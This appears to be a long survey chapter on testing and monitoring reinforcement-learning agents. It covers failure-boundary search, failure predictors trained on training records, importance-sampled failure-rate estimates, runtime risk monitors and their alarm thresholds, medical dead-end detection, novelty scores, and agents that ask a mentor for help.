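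An agent can cross its failure boundary without making a wrong decision at that moment. The driving agent that wrongly goes at 21 metres is past its boundary as soon as the light turns amber, before it has done anything wrong. A robot can also cross the boundary through bad luck, for example if a block slips from a sound grip. To separate these cases, a tester would have to restart from states around the crossing, try other actions and see whether any of them prevents the failure.

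### Mistakes that don't end in failure

All of these tests rely on a clear sign of failure, such as a crash or a dropped block. If an agent takes a slow route or wastes energy, a tester can't tell whether it did badly without knowing how well it could have done. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. One answer is differential testing, where they give several programs the same input and investigate any differences in the outputs. For agents, this requires a second agent about as good as the one being tested, and training one from scratch can take weeks.

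In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) train this second agent, the "challenger", on the records of earlier safety tests. These records contain many successful runs by a competent agent, along with its failures in unusual situations. The challenger learns only from the records, without acting in the environment.

A program then starts both agents from the same state and compares their total rewards. If the challenger earns more, the program reports a case of suboptimal behaviour. It makes new starting states by slightly altering earlier ones, preferring those where the challenger won clearly, the two agents went to different places, or the run was unlike previous ones.

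The researchers used five standard control tasks, with two hours of safety testing and two hours of comparison for each. To count distinct regions, they divided the space of starting states into a grid and counted the cells with at least one case. The table gives averages over five runs for the most effective training method.

| Task | Tested agent's reward | Challengers' reward | Cases found | Distinct regions |
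|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 495.7 | 496.0 | 106 | 81 |
| MountainCar (drive up a hill) | −129.8 | −128.2 | 3,752 | 58 |
| Acrobot (swing up a pendulum) | −81.3 | −84.2 | 5,450 | 467 |
| Hopper (hop on one leg) | 3,162 | 3,204 | 1,739 | 1,649 |
| Walker2D (walk on two legs) | 3,926 | 4,004 | 1,543 | 1,508 |

These tasks are deterministic once the starting state is fixed, so each case proves that the tested agent made at least one wrong decision. The challenger doesn't have to be better overall. In Acrobot, the challengers scored slightly worse on average but still exposed the most cases. Two agents with different policies will each win from some starting states, and He and colleagues counted any win, however small, so the totals are a poor measure of how much value the agent loses. The 3,752 cases in MountainCar also came from only 58 regions.

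The comparison covers whole episodes, so it doesn't identify which decisions lost reward. The loss might come from one bad choice or from a hundred slightly wasteful ones. A tester could look for the source by letting the agent play the first *n* steps and the challenger the rest, then increasing *n* until the total reward drops.

The new search found on average 50.2 per cent more cases than the best of three existing methods for finding safety failures, even when those methods used the same challenger to judge cases. So the states that lead to failures are not necessarily the best places to look for lesser mistakes.

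If the challenger never wins, He and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent is close to optimal. But the challenger learned only from recordings of the agent's behaviour, and the most effective training method keeps it close to the recorded actions. If the agent never tried a better route, the challenger is unlikely to find it, and the test would miss the mistake they both make.

In a version of Hopper with random gusts of wind, one agent can beat another by luck, so a single win is not enough to show which is better. The program therefore ran each agent five times from every starting state and reported a case only if a statistical test gave a probability below 5 per cent that a difference at least this clear would arise by chance. It found 88 cases. With this threshold, it may still report up to one in twenty of the starting states from which the two agents are equally good.

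Retraining the agents on the runs that the challengers had won also reduced failures when the researchers repeated the safety tests, from 77 to 0 in CartPole, from 1,184 to 265 in Acrobot and from 252 to 105 in Walker2D. The researchers compared the retrained agents only with the originals, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra training rather than the choice of runs.

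## Can past failures predict where an agent will fail next?

Starting a test at a boundary state requires a simulator that can put the agent into the middle of a task. Often a tester can choose only the starting conditions, such as the shape of a road or the pose of a robot, and then see whether the run fails. A good agent will fail very few of these runs.

Suppose an agent fails in one episode out of 10,000. Random testing takes 10,000 runs on average to find a failure, and a tester who stops after 10,000 runs has a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs about 30,000 runs, which take about three weeks at a minute each.

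Agents fail much more often while learning than afterward, and the training program usually records the training runs. Several methods use these records to predict which starting conditions are still dangerous.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a failure predictor, a neural network that estimates the probability that an agent fails from a given starting condition. They couldn't train it on the finished agent's failures. One of their agents, trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, failed once in 110,000 episodes, so collecting enough failures would have taken longer than training the agent.

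Uesato and colleagues used the training record instead, leaving out the earliest runs, in which the agent failed very often. For each remaining run, the network received the starting condition, how far training had progressed and how much random noise the training program was adding to the agent's actions. They could then get predictions for the finished agent by setting progress to its maximum and noise to zero.

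The method assumes that weak and strong versions of an agent fail in similar places, but not that they fail equally often. Suppose an early version crashes on 20 per cent of sharp bends and 2 per cent of gentle ones, while the finished agent crashes on 0.02 and 0.002 per cent. A predictor that learned only the early rates would overestimate the finished agent's crash rates by a factor of 1,000, but it would still correctly rank sharp bends as riskier, so a tester could use it to decide which bends to test first.

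To find a failure, a program draws 1,000 random starting conditions (10,000 in the harder of the two tasks), predicts the risk of each, and runs the agent only from the riskiest one. It repeats this with new samples until the agent fails.

### Turning guided tests into a failure rate

The share of guided tests that fail greatly overstates the agent's normal failure rate, because the tester has picked dangerous starting conditions on purpose. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight:

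$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,C_t$$

Here $C_t$ is 1 if run *t* fails and 0 otherwise, $p(x)$ is how often starting condition *x* normally occurs, and $q(x)$ is how often it occurs in the tests. If the tester picks a condition 50 times as often as it normally occurs, a failure there counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased (right on average) as long as the tests can include every starting condition from which the agent may fail.

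Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate varies least if $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the true chance of failure. Suppose one start in a hundred is on an icy road:

| | Icy road | Dry road |
|---|---|---|
| Share of normal starts | 1% | 99% |
| Chance of failure | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Share of guided tests | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of a failure | 0.02 | 2 |

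The normal failure rate is about one in 10,000. Among 10,000 guided tests, about 5,000 are on ice, and about 50 of those fail. Weighting each failure by 0.02 gives an estimate of 50 × 0.02 / 10,000, or one in 10,000, with a standard error of about 20 per cent. With 10,000 random tests, the tester would expect one failure, and the standard error would be about 100 per cent.

A bad predictor makes the estimate unreliable, although it remains unbiased. Suppose the agent really fails on dry roads once in 10,000 starts, making its overall failure rate about two in 10,000, but the tester keeps the same test plan. The 5,000 dry tests will contain no failure 61 per cent of the time, and the tester will then report about half the true rate. In the remaining cases, each dry-road failure adds two in 10,000 to the estimate, making it too high.

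Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but note that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the risk, so testers are less likely to overlook a dangerous condition. A tester can also run random tests alongside the guided ones, and use the random tests' result if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

The method was tested on a car that must avoid the walls of a racetrack and a simulated humanoid that must stay standing. The table gives the typical number of runs needed to find one failure, and the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 per cent confidence.

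| Task | First failure, random | First failure, guided | Failure rate, random | Failure rate, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Across five agents per task, the predictor sped up the search for a failure by a median factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. Including the time to train the predictor, the search was still 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid. The speedup was smaller for estimating the failure rate, because an estimate has to cover all of an agent's weaknesses, while a search can focus on one.

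A simpler method is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures during training. For the humanoid, finding a failure this way took a median of 10,000 runs, far fewer than random testing but about 300 times as many as the predictor needed. One agent no longer failed from any of the old conditions because it had learned to handle those poses, but it still fell from others.

These results are from 2018, and later researchers use the method as a baseline.

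### Searching instead of sampling

Uesato and colleagues only choose among randomly drawn starting conditions. A search can instead change a promising starting condition step by step to make failure more likely.

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to whole episodes. Its method, STARLA, first groups states in which the agent's action values are similar. It divides each value by a constant *d* and rounds up, and states with the same results form one "abstract state". With *d* = 1, a state with values of 4.2 for stopping and 1.3 for going is grouped with one with values of 4.9 and 1.1.

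A random forest (a collection of decision trees) then uses the abstract states that occur in an episode to predict whether the episode is unsafe. It is trained on episodes from the agent's training, with later ones more likely to be included, and on runs of the finished agent.

A genetic algorithm uses this prediction to search for unsafe episodes. It joins the start of one episode to the end of another at a point where both pass through the same abstract state, and it also makes small random changes. It keeps the most promising episodes for the next round, favouring those with a low reward, a high predicted chance of an unsafe state, or a small average difference between the probabilities of the agent's two most likely actions. The last criterion leads the search towards the policy boundary.

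Zolfagharian and colleagues report that STARLA found significantly more failures than random testing with the same number of episodes in CartPole and MountainCar. However, STARLA groups states by the agent's value estimates. If a driving agent assigns the same value to a state with an ambulance and a state with a van, STARLA treats them as the same abstract state and may join two episodes that couldn't follow one another in real traffic. A tester would have to replay the joined episode to confirm the failure.

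*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents Indago, a tool that searches for starting configurations in which an agent is likely to fail. Indago trains a small neural network to classify the configurations the agent met during training as passes or failures. It then searches for a configuration with a high predicted chance of failure and runs only that one in the simulator.

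One version of the search, hill climbing, makes several changed copies of a configuration, keeps the one with the highest prediction and repeats. The search can start from a random configuration or an old failure. It can also use the network's gradient to choose which feature to change. In a parking task, for example, if the gradient shows that the car's initial heading affects the prediction most, the search changes that heading.

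The classifiers were far from accurate. For parking, 24 per cent of the configurations that the classifier marked as failures had failed, and it identified only 17 per cent of all failures. For driving on generated roads, the figures were 25 and 12 per cent, and for a walking humanoid they were 62 and 48 per cent. A search can still benefit from a weak classifier if the predictions guide it toward failures more often than away from them.

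The main baseline was Uesato and colleagues' method of sampling many configurations and testing the riskiest. Biagiola and Tonella report that Indago found 50 per cent more failures, which were also 78 per cent more diverse. They measured diversity by grouping similar failures, then checking how many groups each method reached and how evenly its failures were spread among them.

### Using difficulty instead of past failures

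*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* introduces Prior Random Testing, in which the tester names the conditions that should make the task hardest. These are a high initial speed in CartPole and a long distance between the taxi, the passenger and the destination in the taxi game. The method needs no training record or predictor.

The method otherwise spreads its tests as evenly as it can, by choosing the value farthest from its nearest earlier test. Suppose the tester has tried initial speeds of 0, 10, 30 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. The next test is at 100, which is 30 away from the nearest earlier test, whereas 50 is 20 away. This rule reaches the ends of the scale early. If the hardest value lies elsewhere, the tester supplies a function that moves the early tests there. A second setting controls how closely the tests keep to the preferred points.

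Spreading tests evenly matters because an agent can succeed at a hard version of a task and fail at an easier one, and it also helps find isolated failures. In the experiments, Prior Random Testing needed less than half as much testing as random testing. Uesato and colleagues reported a much larger reduction, but the results aren't directly comparable because the tasks and failure rates were different. However, Prior Random Testing requires only the finished agent.

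### Predicting the run as well as the result

*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a predictor that uses a world model, a neural network that learns from recorded runs how the environment responds to the agent's actions. The network also learns to imitate the agent, so it can generate a whole test run without the simulator or the agent.

Given a starting configuration, DreamTest predicts the agent's first action and the situation that follows, then repeats this for each later action. At each step it estimates the chance that the run ends there and the chance that such an ending would be a failure. Suppose a predicted drive has a 30 per cent chance of ending at step 40 and otherwise ends at step 100. If the chance of a crash is 90 per cent for the earlier ending and 10 per cent for the later one, the drive's score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. DreamTest averages this score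 over several predicted runs.

Xu and colleagues tested it on parking, keeping a humanoid upright, and DonkeyCar, a simulator in which a small car steers by camera. They compared it with five predictors that use only the configuration and the result, including two from Indago. For each task, they then used each method to select 50 configurations and ran the trained agent on them.

The best combination of DreamTest and a search method found on average 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 with the humanoid and 12.2 in DonkeyCar. The best combinations with other predictors found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, though the difference for the humanoid was not statistically significant. Random testing found fewer than one on average in parking and in DonkeyCar. All these predictors were ensembles of ten models.

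When Xu and colleagues kept the trained network but predicted failure directly from the configuration, without imagining the run, the ranking score for DonkeyCar fell from 0.393 to 0.177. The score for the humanoid hardly changed, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the robot falls.

### Two faults in earlier comparisons

Xu and colleagues also found two faults in how researchers had compared such methods. The first is that earlier studies judged predictors by results recorded during training, and these labels may be outdated because the finished agent may behave differently. Suppose that during training, a driving agent approaching a junction with cross traffic drove on whenever it was within 25 metres of the line, and its record contains crashes from distances between just over 20 metres and 25. The finished agent drives on only within 22 metres, so three-fifths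 of that range is now safe.

When Xu and colleagues reran old configurations with the finished agents, the result changed in 2.0 per cent of cases in parking, 7.9 per cent with the humanoid and 10.0 per cent in DonkeyCar. These percentages are small because most configurations had passed before and passed again. Judging by their counts, about 60 per cent of the configurations that had failed in parking and with the humanoid now passed, as did almost 40 per cent in DonkeyCar.

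Improvement explains only some of these changes. For the humanoid, 439 configurations went from failure to pass, but 406 went from pass to failure. Later training may have made the agent worse in places, and some labels also changed by chance, since each comes from a single run.

The table shows how the new labels affect the area under the precision–recall curve. The area is larger when a predictor ranks failures above passes, and a random ranking gives an area about equal to the failure rate.

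| Task | Failure rate, old and new labels | DreamTest, old and new labels | Best other predictor, old and new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 2.6%, 1.4% | 0.156, 0.120 | 0.074, 0.061 |
| Humanoid | 7.0%, 6.6% | 0.210, 0.198 | 0.178, 0.177 |
| DonkeyCar | 11.5%, 12.8% | 0.393, 0.422 | 0.263, 0.304 |

DreamTest stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 111 to 97 per cent in parking, from 18 to 12 per cent with the humanoid and from 49 to 39 per cent in DonkeyCar. Old failures therefore still help predict new ones, even though many are outdated. The scores are far below 1, so a tester must still run each suspect configuration to learn whether the agent fails.

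The second fault is that earlier studies counted repeated failures as successes. A search that starts from old failures can return the configuration it started from or a copy of another old one. In DonkeyCar, a genetic search guided by DreamTest produced 36.8 failures per 50 tests, but 33.0 of these were exact repeats of recorded failures and only 3.8 were new. Ranking fresh random configurations by their DreamTest score found 12.2 new failures. Judged by total failures, the genetic search would have looked better even though it found fewer new ones.

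The correction also weakens the case for Indago's seeded search, which keeps a clear advantage only in parking. With a single classifier of Indago's type, hill climbing from old failures found 4.8 new failures in parking, while ranking random configurations with the same type of classifier found 2.0. The counts were 10.8 and 11.6 with the humanoid, and 5.7 and 4.2 in DonkeyCar.

Even the corrected count is based on a loose definition of "new". A failure counts as new if its configuration differs from every old failure's in at least one number after rounding to four decimal places, so shifting one bend very slightly would be enough. Xu and colleagues therefore also grouped failures by how the agent behaved. In DonkeyCar, the genetic search's new failures fell into an average of 1.1 groups per run, compared with 4.8 for ranking.

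### Do world models put the boundary in the right place?

DreamTest only has to rank dangerous configurations above safe ones. Locating the pass/fail boundary is harder, because the predictor must also estimate how much the risk changes between similar configurations. In WorldFailBench, Zhang and colleagues tested seven world models on this harder task. The models generate images of what a robot would see, and the real policy acts on those images, so the world model replaces only the environment.

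On each of two simulated robot platforms, the study selected 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points in ten runs per condition. It then measured the rates again with new random seeds so that lucky runs wouldn't distort the comparison. Each world model had to reproduce the difference within each pair.

On the platform with two-armed robots, the best model for each kind of change identified the less reliable condition in 68.5 per cent of cases for position, 59.0 per cent for orientation and 75.8 per cent for size. Repeated runs in the original simulator agreed in 95 to 100 per cent. (A model that predicted equal success rates counted as wrong, so a score below 50 per cent doesn't necessarily mean that its guesses were worse than chance.)

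The models also understated the difference in success across the boundary in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one task, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100 per cent to zero. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

These results don't contradict DreamTest's. DreamTest's model learns from one agent's own training runs, and Xu and colleagues didn't test it on neighbouring pairs. A predictor may correctly rate sharp bends as dangerous in general but fail to identify the angle at which the agent starts to fail. Testers can still use such a predictor to choose useful tests, but they need real or simulated runs to find the boundary between passing and failing.

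### Why a predicted failure doesn't identify the mistake

If an agent makes many decisions, even a perfect failure predictor would give little information about which one was wrong. In the amber-light example with cross traffic, it would mark the strip between 20 and 22 metres, and that would be enough to identify the wrong decision because the agent makes only one. But the humanoid in DreamTest's experiments acts for up to 300 steps, and a prediction based on its starting pose cannot single out any of them.

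Some environments guarantee that the agent could have succeeded. For example, Biagiola and Tonella's parking task excludes configurations in which a parked car occupies the target space. A failure in that task means the agent chose badly at some point, but it doesn't show when. Without such a guarantee, the predictor may flag states where no policy could have prevented the failure, such as when a car can't stop on sheet ice.

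DreamTest trains its failure estimate only on the last state of each recorded run, although its imagined runs seem to offer more detail. Xu and colleagues chose this to avoid blaming earlier states for a later outcome. STARLA's predictor does use earlier states, and Zolfagharian and colleagues also derive rules that describe unsafe episodes. Such a rule might pick out a skid that nearly always precedes a crash, even though the agent's mistake was approaching the bend too fast.

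Runs generated by a world model can also show failures in the wrong part of the task. In one WorldFailBench task, a robot had to arrange blocks by size. In the original simulator, 66 per cent of runs failed while the robot was grasping the small block and 16 per cent while it was placing a block. In one world model, the figures were 6 and 46 per cent, so an engineer who relied on it would have tried to improve placing instead of grasping.

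Failure predictors also miss wrong decisions that don't lead to failure, such as driving on at 21 metres when the junction is empty, because those runs count as passes. When a run does fail, a risk estimate updated during the run could at least show when the danger rose.

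## How can a monitor use risk estimates while the agent acts?

As the agent acts, a monitor repeatedly computes a risk score, compares it with a threshold, and either lets the agent continue or steps in. *SafetyDrift* (2026), which describes a monitor for AI agents, lists four ways to step in: block the action, add a warning to the agent's input, pause until a person approves, or suggest a safer action. A robot or car may instead switch to a simpler controller that brings it to a stop.

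The check has to be fast. As *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out, the time a monitor spends on diagnosis may itself allow the collision. A car at 30 metres a second covers 15 metres in half a second. SafetyDrift's monitor looks up the probability of a violation in a table, which takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond. (For 15 per cent of steps, though, a language model first has to classify the action, and that takes much longer.)

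### What a threshold costs

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are costly mistakes. The monitor flags the riskiest 5 per cent, and these contain 47 of the mistakes. (The 5 and 47 per cent are borrowed from the *Beamrider* result, which concerned deaths rather than wrong decisions.)

| | Costly mistakes | Other decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 47 | 453 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 53 | 9,447 | 9,500 |

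Only 47 of the 500 alarms (9.4 per cent) are correct, and the monitor misses 53 mistakes. The monitor is still informative, since mistakes are about 17 times as common among flagged decisions as among the rest. But a supervisor would find nothing seriously wrong in about nine out of ten alarms, and might start to dismiss them.

If each alarm costs 1 to check, the monitor pays for itself only if catching a mistake saves more than 500/47, or about 10.6. For a single decision, the monitor should step in when

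$$p \times L > c$$

where *p* is the probability of a mistake, *L* the loss that stepping in would prevent, and *c* the cost of stepping in. With *c* = 1 and *L* = 20, the threshold is a probability of 5 per cent. If stepping in works only half the time, *L* halves and the threshold doubles.

Alarms are less reliable when mistakes are rare. If the agent made only 10 serious mistakes and the monitor caught the same share of them, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. The monitor also flags 4.6 per cent of decisions that are not serious mistakes, so if alarms were independent, a run of 100 such decisions would have a 99 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

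A monitor gives earlier warnings when it is set to raise alarms at a lower estimated risk. *ProbGuard* (Wang, 2025) describes a monitor that steps in when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a set level. In tests with self-driving cars and household robots, it gave up to 15.84 seconds' warning at a setting with no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds at stricter settings. These are maximums, so a typical warning may leave much less time.

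### Predicting failure from the agent's action values

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor from the team that built STARLA, the search for unsafe episodes. The method runs the trained agent from many starting states and labels each run as safe or unsafe. Like STARLA, it groups states into abstract states by the agent's action values. It then trains a random forest to predict from the abstract states in a run whether the run ends in a violation.

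During a new run, the forest receives a list of the abstract states visited so far, without their order or frequency. The average of its trees' predictions is the estimated probability of a violation. The monitor calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval from the disagreement between trees and sounds the alarm when the upper end reaches 50 per cent. If 100 trees gave an average of 45 per cent with a standard deviation of 40 points, the interval would run from about 37 to 53 per cent and the alarm would sound. The interval doesn't measure how far the estimate may be from the true probability, because adding trees would narrow it without adding evidence.

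The researchers tested SMARLA on 1,000 runs of each of three tasks. Depending on the task, a violation meant moving the cart too far from the centre, driving over the left edge of the valley, or hitting another car.

| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Share of alarms correct | Average steps left at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 90% | 104.5 |
| Mountain-Car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 99% | 74 |
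| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 47% | 3 |

On average, 71 per cent of the run remained in Cart-Pole, 77 per cent in Mountain-Car and 45 per cent on the highway. The highway figure amounts to only about three decisions, and in the worst case there was just one.

Waiting until the lower end of the interval reached 50 per cent cut the false alarms to 0, 1 and 38. It also delayed the average alarm from step 41 to step 57 in Cart-Pole, and from step 21 to step 44 in Mountain-Car.

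The long warnings in the first two tasks are less surprising given that both environments are deterministic and SMARLA assumes an agent that always takes the same action in the same state. The starting state therefore determines whether the run fails, so a perfect predictor could predict any failure before the first step. Highway traffic is harder to predict, and the agent sees only part of it.

Zolfagharian and colleagues let every run finish so they could check the predictions. Their results don't show how many violations a person or a backup controller could have prevented after the alarm.

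An alarm does not identify which decision was wrong. In one highway run, the agent moved into the right-hand lane and sped up during the first three steps. A slower car later appeared ahead, but the estimated risk began to rise only at step 12 and passed 50 per cent at step 14. If speeding up was the mistake, the alarm came more than ten steps after it.

Sometimes the agent enters an abstract state that never occurred in the monitor's training data. The monitor could stop the agent, or it could ignore that state and rely on the others. The researchers chose to ignore it because there were few such states and the predictions were still correct. But on a road unlike any in the test runs, the monitor would be ignoring the clearest sign that its forecast may be unreliable.

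### When no treatment can help

An alarm is useful only if something can still prevent the failure. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) look for medical dead-ends, which they define as patient states from which death is unavoidable, whatever treatment follows. The states just before a dead-end matter most, because they may offer the last chance to avoid it.

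Researchers can't experiment on patients to find out which treatments are fatal, so the method learns from hospital records. It trains two networks, both without discounting. The first learns the optimal action values $Q_D$ for a reward of −1 at death and 0 otherwise, and the second learns $Q_R$ for a reward of 1 at recovery. If these values were exact, $-Q_D(s,a)$ would be the lowest probability of death that the best later care could achieve after treatment *a*, and $Q_R(s,a)$ would be the highest achievable probability of recovery. The second network would be redundant if the values were exact and the threshold were known. Since both networks make errors, the method uses the second to confirm the first.

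The theory also limits how often a policy should choose a dangerous treatment:

$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

If a treatment leads to death at least 80 per cent of the time even with the best later care, the policy should choose it at most 20 per cent of the time.

The method judges a state by the median value over all available treatments. It raises a red flag when the median of $Q_D$ is at most −0.25 and the median of $Q_R$ is at most 0.75. A yellow flag, with thresholds of −0.15 and 0.85, gives an earlier but less reliable warning. A red flag therefore means that the estimated chance of death after a typical treatment is at least 25 per cent. Fatemi and colleagues chose these thresholds to keep both false positives and false negatives low, and they warn doctors not to treat a red flag as proof of a dead-end.

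The researchers used the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The records contain 44 measurements, averaged over four-hour blocks, and 25 combinations of fluid and blood-pressure drugs. The researchers tested the method on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died.

Twenty-four hours before death, the method flagged more than 12 per cent of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6 per cent. Forty-eight hours before death, it classified 2.7 per cent of these patients as being in dead-ends, with a false-positive rate of 0.2 per cent. If the 48-hour rates applied to the whole test group, the method would flag about 8 patients who died and 5 who survived. More than a third of the flags would be wrong, despite the low false-positive rate, because far more patients survived than died.

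A lasting flag is more informative. About 33 per cent of the patients who died had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5 per cent of survivors. In a group of this size, that is about 92 patients who died and 13 who survived. But waiting eight hours to see whether a flag lasts uses up time in which treatment might help.

The estimated values began to fall 4 to 8 hours before the first flag. At that point, the treatments doctors gave had lower estimated values than the best fifth of the options. This suggests that better treatments were available, but the same networks supplied the estimates, and nobody tested the alternatives on patients. The records count a patient as dead from the last entry before an expected death, which may be when staff disconnect life support. Some flags may therefore predict a decision to end treatment. The researchers had not tested the method on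 another hospital's data.

In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) present a later version that estimates the whole distribution of outcomes but averages only the worst part, such as the worst tenth. They report warnings 10 hours earlier on average and 20 per cent more detections.

Part of such a gain can come from a stricter threshold. Suppose a treatment carries a 5 per cent risk of death. The average of $Q_D$'s outcomes is −0.05, but the average of the worst tenth is −0.5, because half of those outcomes are deaths. When the outcome is either death or recovery and the estimates are exact, the worst-tenth average is ten times the ordinary average until it reaches −1. A threshold of −0.25 on the worst-tenth average would therefore flag any risk above 2.5 per cent. A comparison has to hold the false-alarm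 rate fixed to show that the new estimates are better.

### Small gaps, high stakes or novelty

When records of failures are not available, a monitor may have to rely on a simpler trigger, such as a small gap between the estimated values of the top two actions, a large difference between those of the best and worst actions, or a state unlike those in training. The table shows how these three triggers apply to driving examples from earlier sections if the monitor flags gaps below 0.5 and best-minus-worst differences above 5.

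| What the agent does | Loss | Small gap | High stakes | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a broken-down van on the right instead of the left | 0.1 | Flagged | Flagged | – |
| Waits at a red light | 0 | – | Flagged | – |
| Goes at 21 metres with cross traffic | 10.1 | Flagged | – | – |
| Brakes hard on ice at −15 degrees | Large | – | Flagged | Flagged |
| Drives on for an ambulance that looks like a van | 10 | – | – | – |

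If the agent's values are accurate, a small gap between them mostly flags choices where picking the wrong action would make little difference. The trigger catches the serious mistake in the third row only because the agent's wrong estimates for stopping and going happen to be nearly equal at 21 metres.

Tanwisuth and Leja nevertheless propose that an agent's representation of a state should record how much better the best action is than the others, and that the agent should abstain when this margin is small. Their position paper includes no experiments, and they name three open problems. Margins may be hard to compute when there are many actions, hard to learn without the true rewards, and hard to turn into a threshold when people disagree about how bad an error or a delay would be.

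Asking for help whenever the gap is small can cause a lot of delay. On the ten-kilometre stretch of motorway where the left lane is better by 0.05, an agent making ten decisions a second at 30 metres a second would ask about 3,300 times. Each answer could gain it at most 0.05, by keeping it out of the second-best lane. A small gap is a better reason to ask for help in states where the agent's estimates are known to be poor.

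A high-stakes trigger produces another kind of false alarm, firing at every red light, including the thousands where the agent correctly waits. It also misses the mistake at 21 metres, because the agent underestimates the stakes there.

A novelty monitor can catch the confident mistake on ice, but it also raises an alarm when the street lamps in a new town have an unusual colour. It can't flag the ambulance, which is a blind spot.

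### Stopping an agent in unfamiliar surroundings

A common novelty score comes from random network distillation. Engineers create one neural network with random weights and leave it unchanged. They train a second network to reproduce the first network's outputs on the states that the agent visits in training. The second network's error is usually low for familiar states and high for unfamiliar ones, so it serves as the novelty score.

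In *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Selby and Staley (2022) make the score more sensitive by passing the fixed network's output through sin(β*x*). A larger β makes this output vary more rapidly from state to state, so a network trained to predict it in one region is less likely to predict it correctly elsewhere.

They trained an agent on a version of *Breakout* with a black background and then made the background lighter. Without the sine function, the scores differed from those in training only after a severe change. With a well-chosen β, they also differed after smaller changes. The monitor uses a running estimate of the average score to decide when to switch to a safer controller. In one example with a grey level of 15 (black is 0), it would have stopped the agent at step 50.

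Averaging suits a lasting change, such as a new background, but can mask a single unusual state. The experiment also treats every state outside the training range as unsafe. It doesn't show that the agent played worse on the grey background, so it tests only whether the monitor detects a change, not whether the alarm prevents mistakes.

### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

An agent in an unfamiliar state could ask someone what to do instead of stopping. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proves that asking can work even when some errors are permanent.

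No agent can solve this problem alone. One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know which is which. It can't learn by trying both, because the first choice is final. In one model, the agent can therefore ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state before the agent acts.

The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar states and asks for help only in unfamiliar ones, since asking every time would be safe but pointless. It assumes that what it learned in one state also applies in similar states, but less reliably the more the states differ. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption "local generalization".

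They prove that the number of questions and the agent's total shortfall in reward relative to the mentor both grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the average of each per step approaches zero. The shortfall is measured over the agent's and mentor's whole runs from the same start, so an agent that crashes early doesn't count as successful even if it acts as well as possible afterward.

The guarantee weakens quickly as states become more complex. For states described by *n* dimensions, the bound on the shortfall over *T* steps grows as

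$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

Ignoring constants, the bound per step after a million steps is about 0.03 for one dimension and 0.53 for ten. With ten dimensions, reducing it to 0.1 would take 10²² steps. The similarity measure must also reflect what matters for the decision. If it assigns an ambulance and a van a distance of zero, the agent will have no reason to ask.

Experiments show that learning when to ask for help is hard. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) study an agent that can hand control to an expert and take it back at any step. Each step under the expert's control reduces the agent's reward by a fixed share of the expert's average reward per step. If that share is 100 per cent, an agent that always hands over control ends up with a reward of about zero.

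The agent has to learn its rule for handing over control without access to the expert or the new tasks. To choose between rules, the researchers simulate this problem by training a weak agent on only a few tasks and using the original agent as the expert. A rule that helps the weak agent on the training tasks may help the original agent on harder ones.

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments, with more than 2,600 learned rules. No method was consistently best, and all of them fell well short of the best rules that could be found by training on the test tasks.

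### When the agent notices its own mistake

Language-model agents can comment on their own work, so they might be able to act as their own monitors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs in which such agents repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. People marked the first mistake in each run. A decision counted as a mistake if the agent chose to change something, the choice was wrong given the evidence available, and it led away from a solution.

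In 588 runs (23 per cent of all runs and about 43 per cent of failures), the agent failed without any single decisive mistake. A monitor that judges each decision separately may miss these failures. For example, if an agent makes 20 poor choices that each lose 0.5, it loses 10 in total but never triggers an alarm set at a loss of 1 per decision. A monitor that tracks the whole run, as SMARLA does, has a better chance of catching them.

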